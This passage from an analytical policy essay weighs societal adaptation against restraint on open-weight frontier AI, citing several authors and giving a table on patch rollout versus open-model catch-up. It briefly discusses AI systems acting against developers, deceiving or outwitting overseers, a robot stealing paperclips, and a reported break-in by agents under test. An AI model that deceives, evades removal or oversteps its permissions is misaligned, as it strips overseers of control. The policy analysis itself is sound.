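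*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the acceptable level of risk depend on how resilient the receiving society is. A model might then be safe enough to release in one country but too dangerous in another with weaker defenses. This standard is hard to apply to open weights, which people in both countries can download.

Adaptation is least convincing against AI systems that act against their developers. Toner says her argument doesn't cover them, because people have long experience with dangerous tools and none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues discuss losing control to AI, but mainly as a gradual process in which institutions hand over more and more decisions. They suggest requiring human approval for the most important decisions and giving agencies the power to remove an AI that does harm, though an agency might be unable to remove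 a system that could outwit it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements settled the question. They expect organizations to try an AI on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by an AI as an engineering problem, since developers can examine the system's internal workings and use other AI to help detect the deception.

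The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of this reply, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing and nobody had put them in charge of anything important. But it also supports the advice to strengthen defences, since better security might have stopped the agents whatever their goal was. Stronger defences are less reassuring against a superintelligent system, which could look for weaknesses its defenders had missed.

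### Combining adaptation with delay

Adaptation and restraint can make each other more effective. For the software flaw discussed earlier, the table shows the share of machines that still lack the fix when open models catch up.

| When open models catch up | Fix reaches 90% of machines in six months | Fix reaches 90% of machines in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 68% | 46% |
| Month 7 | 22% | 5% |
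| Month 10 | 7% | 0.5% |

If open models would otherwise catch up in month 7, delaying them by three months helps about as much as installing fixes twice as fast. Doing both leaves about one machine in 200 exposed, compared with more than one in five without either measure.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for this reason. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which discusses open-weight models, argues that preparation should reinforce AI governance, not replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that developers' precautions will miss some incidents, so societies will need to prepare even if restraint mostly works. IFP supports chip export controls but thinks they give the United States only a temporary lead, which it will waste unless it uses the time to steer the technology.

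Kapoor and Narayanan accept some of this. In 2026 they wrote that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they called chip controls a modest intervention. They are much more wary of trying to keep a capability scarce for years. They ask supporters of such restrictions where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers can travel.

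Adaptation and restraint conflict most directly over open weights. Releasing them lets local defenders build their own protection without depending on a distant company, but it also gives attackers the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously supporting open releases and being ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect. But nobody can recall released weights, so a government that changes course can affect only later releases.
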